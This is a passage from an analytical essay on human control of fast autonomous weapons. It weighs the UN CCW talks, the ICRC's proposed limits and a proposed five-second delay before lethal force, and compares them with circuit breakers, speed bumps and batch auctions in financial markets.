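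According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The mandate keeps the main military powers in the talks, but it lets any of them veto the outcome, including those with the most to gain from fast autonomous weapons. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, concludes that governments serious about rules must pursue them elsewhere. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, had warned in September that moving to another forum would deepen the divisions.

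### Which limits would hold in a fast fight?

Short decision time would affect the various kinds of limit in the experts' drafts differently. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, would restrict an autonomous weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it could make by itself. A commander can set all of these limits before the fighting starts, so they take no time during it, and they reduce the damage if the weapon is wrong. For example, a weapon that chose the wrong target 10 per cent of the time would make about 20 mistakes over 200 attacks. If it had to stop after five attacks and wait for a person, it would make at most five mistakes before stopping, and 0.5 on average.

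The draft also requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", which is much harder at high speed. If a supervisor needs three seconds to understand what is happening and two more to stop a weapon that fires twice a second, the weapon fires ten shots first. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias but sets no minimum time for a human decision.

Before the September session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for two stricter limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger. The other would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon. The limits would suit a fast battle fairly well, because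 they permit automatic defence against missiles and forbid the attacks in which a mistake is most likely to kill a civilian. They would not help an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target proposed by software.

There is little direct evidence so far on whether a government would abandon such limits under pressure. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) presents the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract terms as a warning. But that dispute was over whether a supplier could set the limits, and Directive 3000.09 remained in force. A better test would be a war in which an opponent was winning with automated weapons and the Pentagon had to decide whether to keep its own reviews.

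### Five seconds before firing

ARI would instead regulate time directly. Its analyst Jacqueline Viteznik wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Five seconds is the midpoint of the three to seven seconds drivers take to build up an understanding of the road. For an upper limit, ARI cites combat identification research in which soldiers were significantly worse at telling friend from foe when position data arrived about ten seconds late.

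That second finding is weak evidence about required delays because it concerns old data, and an operator who waits ten seconds in front of a live display still sees where everything is now. The finding would matter if the display froze during the pause, or if the weapon fired at the target's earlier position.

The rule would be a default with exceptions:

- It would cover lethal decisions about people, and about "platforms" such as ships and aircraft, when the attack is not urgent.
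- It would exclude defences against munitions already in flight, such as Trophy on tanks and the guns that shoot down mortar shells.
- Commanders could waive it for operational need.
- They could also require longer pauses where many civilians are present or the target is unusually ambiguous.

ARI's rule needs its exclusion for incoming munitions, because the Phalanx gun has about five seconds against a subsonic missile and the pause would use up all of them. But the exclusion depends on the computer classifying the target correctly. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as a missile, so the exclusion would have applied and the operator would have received no extra time, even though ARI uses this case to support its proposal. A safer exclusion would depend on something the computer does not decide, such as whether friendly aircraft are using that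 airspace.

#### Can anyone judge a target in five seconds?

Five seconds is enough to notice an obvious mistake, but probably not enough to check a plausible one. A rough estimate comes from the keystroke-level model, which Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published in 1980 to predict how long a practised user takes to do something on a computer. It allows 1.35 seconds for each mental step, 1.1 for moving the pointer and about 0.2 for a click. Suppose an operator does the simplest possible check:

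1. Decide which other sensor to consult (1.35 seconds).
2. Point to its display and click (1.3 seconds).
3. Compare it with the recommendation (1.35 seconds).
4. Decide whether to attack (1.35 seconds).
5. Point to the button and click (1.3 seconds).

The total is about 6.7 seconds, even if the display loads instantly and the operator makes no errors. ARI's essay opens with a naval officer who has no time to ask whether an intercepted signal came from the boat on her screen, or whether the software had ever seen that type of hull, and five seconds would not be enough for her to answer either question.

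The five-second rule sets a minimum, so the officer could take longer. It would mainly discourage haste, since she gains nothing by approving a target after one second if the weapon cannot fire until the fifth. But if the software recommends 12 targets at once, all 12 delays can run at the same time, leaving her about 0.4 seconds for each. To prevent this, the rule would have to give each reviewer five seconds per target, one after another.

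In planned bombing, the pause would add little delay. At the Iran war's average of 340 targets a day, five seconds per target adds up to 28 minutes for a single reviewer. Such a short pause would also achieve little, because establishing who is in a building takes much longer.

#### The lost tempo

ARI acknowledges the main military objection, that an opponent without the delay could act first. In five seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres, and a supersonic missile covers more than four kilometres. ARI replies that American forces already operate with slow networks and outdated data, and that Aegis and Patriot still leave their supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

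This reply is only partly convincing. An army doesn't choose the delay caused by a slow network, and its engineers are trying to remove that delay. ARI also describes the existing windows as lasting "low single-digit seconds", so some may be shorter than five, and those systems would need either a slower procedure or a waiver. The objection is strongest at close range. For a missile that flies for ten minutes, a five-second wait adds less than 1 per cent to the time between the recommendation and the explosion.

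A waiver would protect soldiers in an emergency, but a frightened commander might treat a whole war as an emergency. Waivers would be harder to abuse if they expired after a few hours and a record of each went to someone outside the unit.

### What happened when markets slowed down

Financial markets have tried several ways of slowing automated trading and have measured the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the best-known failure, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

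At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

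At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The pause was as long as the one ARI proposes, but nobody had to make a judgement during it. It worked because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and interrupted the feedback loop between their programs.

Other exchanges had not stopped trading, and individual shares kept falling there. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their recent values, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

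| Design | How it works | Who gains time |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker (United States) | Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent; it ends for the day at 20 per cent | People |
| Limits on single shares (United States) | Trading stops for at least five minutes if a share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds | People |
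| Speed bump (the exchange IEX) | Every incoming order waits 350 microseconds | The exchange's software |
| Batch auction | Orders that arrive within a short interval trade together at one price | Nobody, but being first is worth much less |

#### Circuit breakers

The American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before they took effect. The group's members had helped design the system, so they were not neutral.

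China had a worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market at 7 per cent. The market hit both limits on the first day. It hit both again three days later and closed after less than half an hour, and regulators suspended the breaker that night. Because the two limits were so close together, traders who returned after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

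*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) models this "magnet effect", in which a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the limit as prices approach it. A re-alerting race has the same structure, because each side hurries to act before it loses the chance. Any military pause that starts at a known level of tension would carry this risk, which a pause that always applies would avoid.

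#### A delay of 350 microseconds

IEX sends each incoming order through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. When the price of a share rises on other exchanges, a fast trader could otherwise buy at the old price on IEX before IEX updated its prices. The coil delays the trader's order but not the price data IEX receives, so IEX can update its prices before the order arrives.

The coil's delay doesn't help people directly, because even a quick human reaction takes about 700 times as long. It protects slower traders by giving the exchange's software time to catch up. In a command centre, a comparable pause could give a second sensor time to confirm the first sensor's reading before any recommendation appeared.

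Slowing one exchange does not slow the market, because firms still compete on speed at the others. IEX handles only a few per cent of American share trading. When the Canadian exchange Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015, it exempted some of the traders who post prices for others to accept. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that those traders benefited at the expense of traders on other exchanges.

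#### Making it pointless to be first

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) examined brief gaps between the price of stock-index futures in Chicago and that of a matching fund in New York. A trader who spots such a gap can buy the cheaper one and sell the other. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit from each barely changed. Firms had to spend more on faster technology to capture about the same profit.

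The cause, they argued, is that exchanges handle orders one at a time, so being a millionth of a second faster can win the whole prize. They proposed collecting orders over an interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price. A small advantage in speed matters only if news arrives at the very end of the interval:

share of the time in which speed matters = speed advantage ÷ length of the interval

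A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than a rival would have an advantage 0.1 per cent of the time. Even then, several fast traders would have to compete by offering better prices.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) measured races between traders in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts to trade, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. For the largest companies' shares, there was about one race a minute. Races most commonly lasted five to ten millionths of a second. They made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by about 17 per cent, but they inferred this from the races and did not observe an exchange that had ended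 them.

Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for years, eventually every five seconds. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, partly to follow practice abroad. A regulator may give up even a working alternative to the race for speed to stay in line with faster markets.

#### Clicking through a warning

A more recent accident shows how ineffective a human check can be. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (2024), the trader could override a warning without scrolling down to read all its alerts. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Refusing such a large order outright would have worked better than asking the trader to confirm it. The UN draft's limit on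 the number of autonomous attacks is closer to an outright refusal.

### Why one regulator makes it easier

Two hostile governments have no shared regulator or court to impose pauses and settle disputes, as American stock exchanges do. The SEC can impose the same pause on every American exchange and punish a firm that evades it. It introduced uniform pauses within weeks of the flash crash, because the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in falling shares while its competitors carried on. When the trading firm Citadel Securities objected to a type of order that IEX had built around its coil, a federal court settled the dispute in 2022.

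Exchanges also record the time of every order, which is how Aquilina and colleagues could study races lasting a few microseconds. Armies keep their logs secret. A pause in trading stops all traders at once, so none of them can use it to gain an advantage, whereas an army that pauses alone gives its opponent time to act. Exchanges can also cancel trades made in error, but the damage from a mistaken strike can't be undone.

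A government can copy some of these market rules within its own forces, because it regulates them. It could stop an automated defence after an unusual burst of firing, much as the Chicago exchange stopped trading. It can't copy batch auctions directly, since nobody can collect two armies' attacks and carry them out together. Batch auctions are meant to reduce the advantage of being first, and Schelling and Halperin favoured nuclear forces that can survive an attack for the same reason.

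### The three approaches compared

| | Restricting fast weapons | Rules on automation | Required delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on incentives | Reduces the pressure to automate, unless other weapons are just as fast | Leaves the pressure in place and forbids giving in to it | Ends the reward for rushing if both sides comply, but rewards a side that cheats |
| Verifiability | Good for large missiles and satellites, poor for software | Poor beforehand; logs can later show whether a person gave the order | Poor beforehand; logs can later show how long the person waited |
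| Cost to defence | Loss of the weapon and everything else it could do | High in close combat unless the rule exempts it | Negligible for planned strikes, possibly fatal in ship defence |
| Behaviour in a crisis | Holds if rebuilding takes months | An order can end it at once | A waiver or a changed setting can end it in seconds |

Restricting weapons has the clearest advantage in a crisis. A frightened government can cancel a directive or a delay immediately, but rebuilding a class of missiles it has destroyed takes time. However, a government that restricts its weapons has to persuade its rivals to disarm too or accept being weaker than they are, while it can adopt automation rules or required delays alone.

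Rules on automation are the best choice where a machine's mistake would be catastrophic and few people want to delegate the decision anyway, as with nuclear launch. They can also bar autonomous weapons from attacking people while still allowing automated defenses on ships. Their weakness is that an officer can comply by pressing a button without considering the decision.

Delays address that weakness only if they give reviewers enough time to check something. Half an hour of review before an attack on a building is a serious safeguard, and looks feasible even at the pace of the Iran war. A five-second delay would mostly catch slips, but it is still worth requiring when the attack is not urgent, because it adds so little time.

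The three approaches also affect one another. A two-minute pause takes up 40 per cent of a five-minute warning but less than 7 per cent of a 30-minute one. A government would therefore find a delay easier to keep if limits on missiles had first lengthened the warning.
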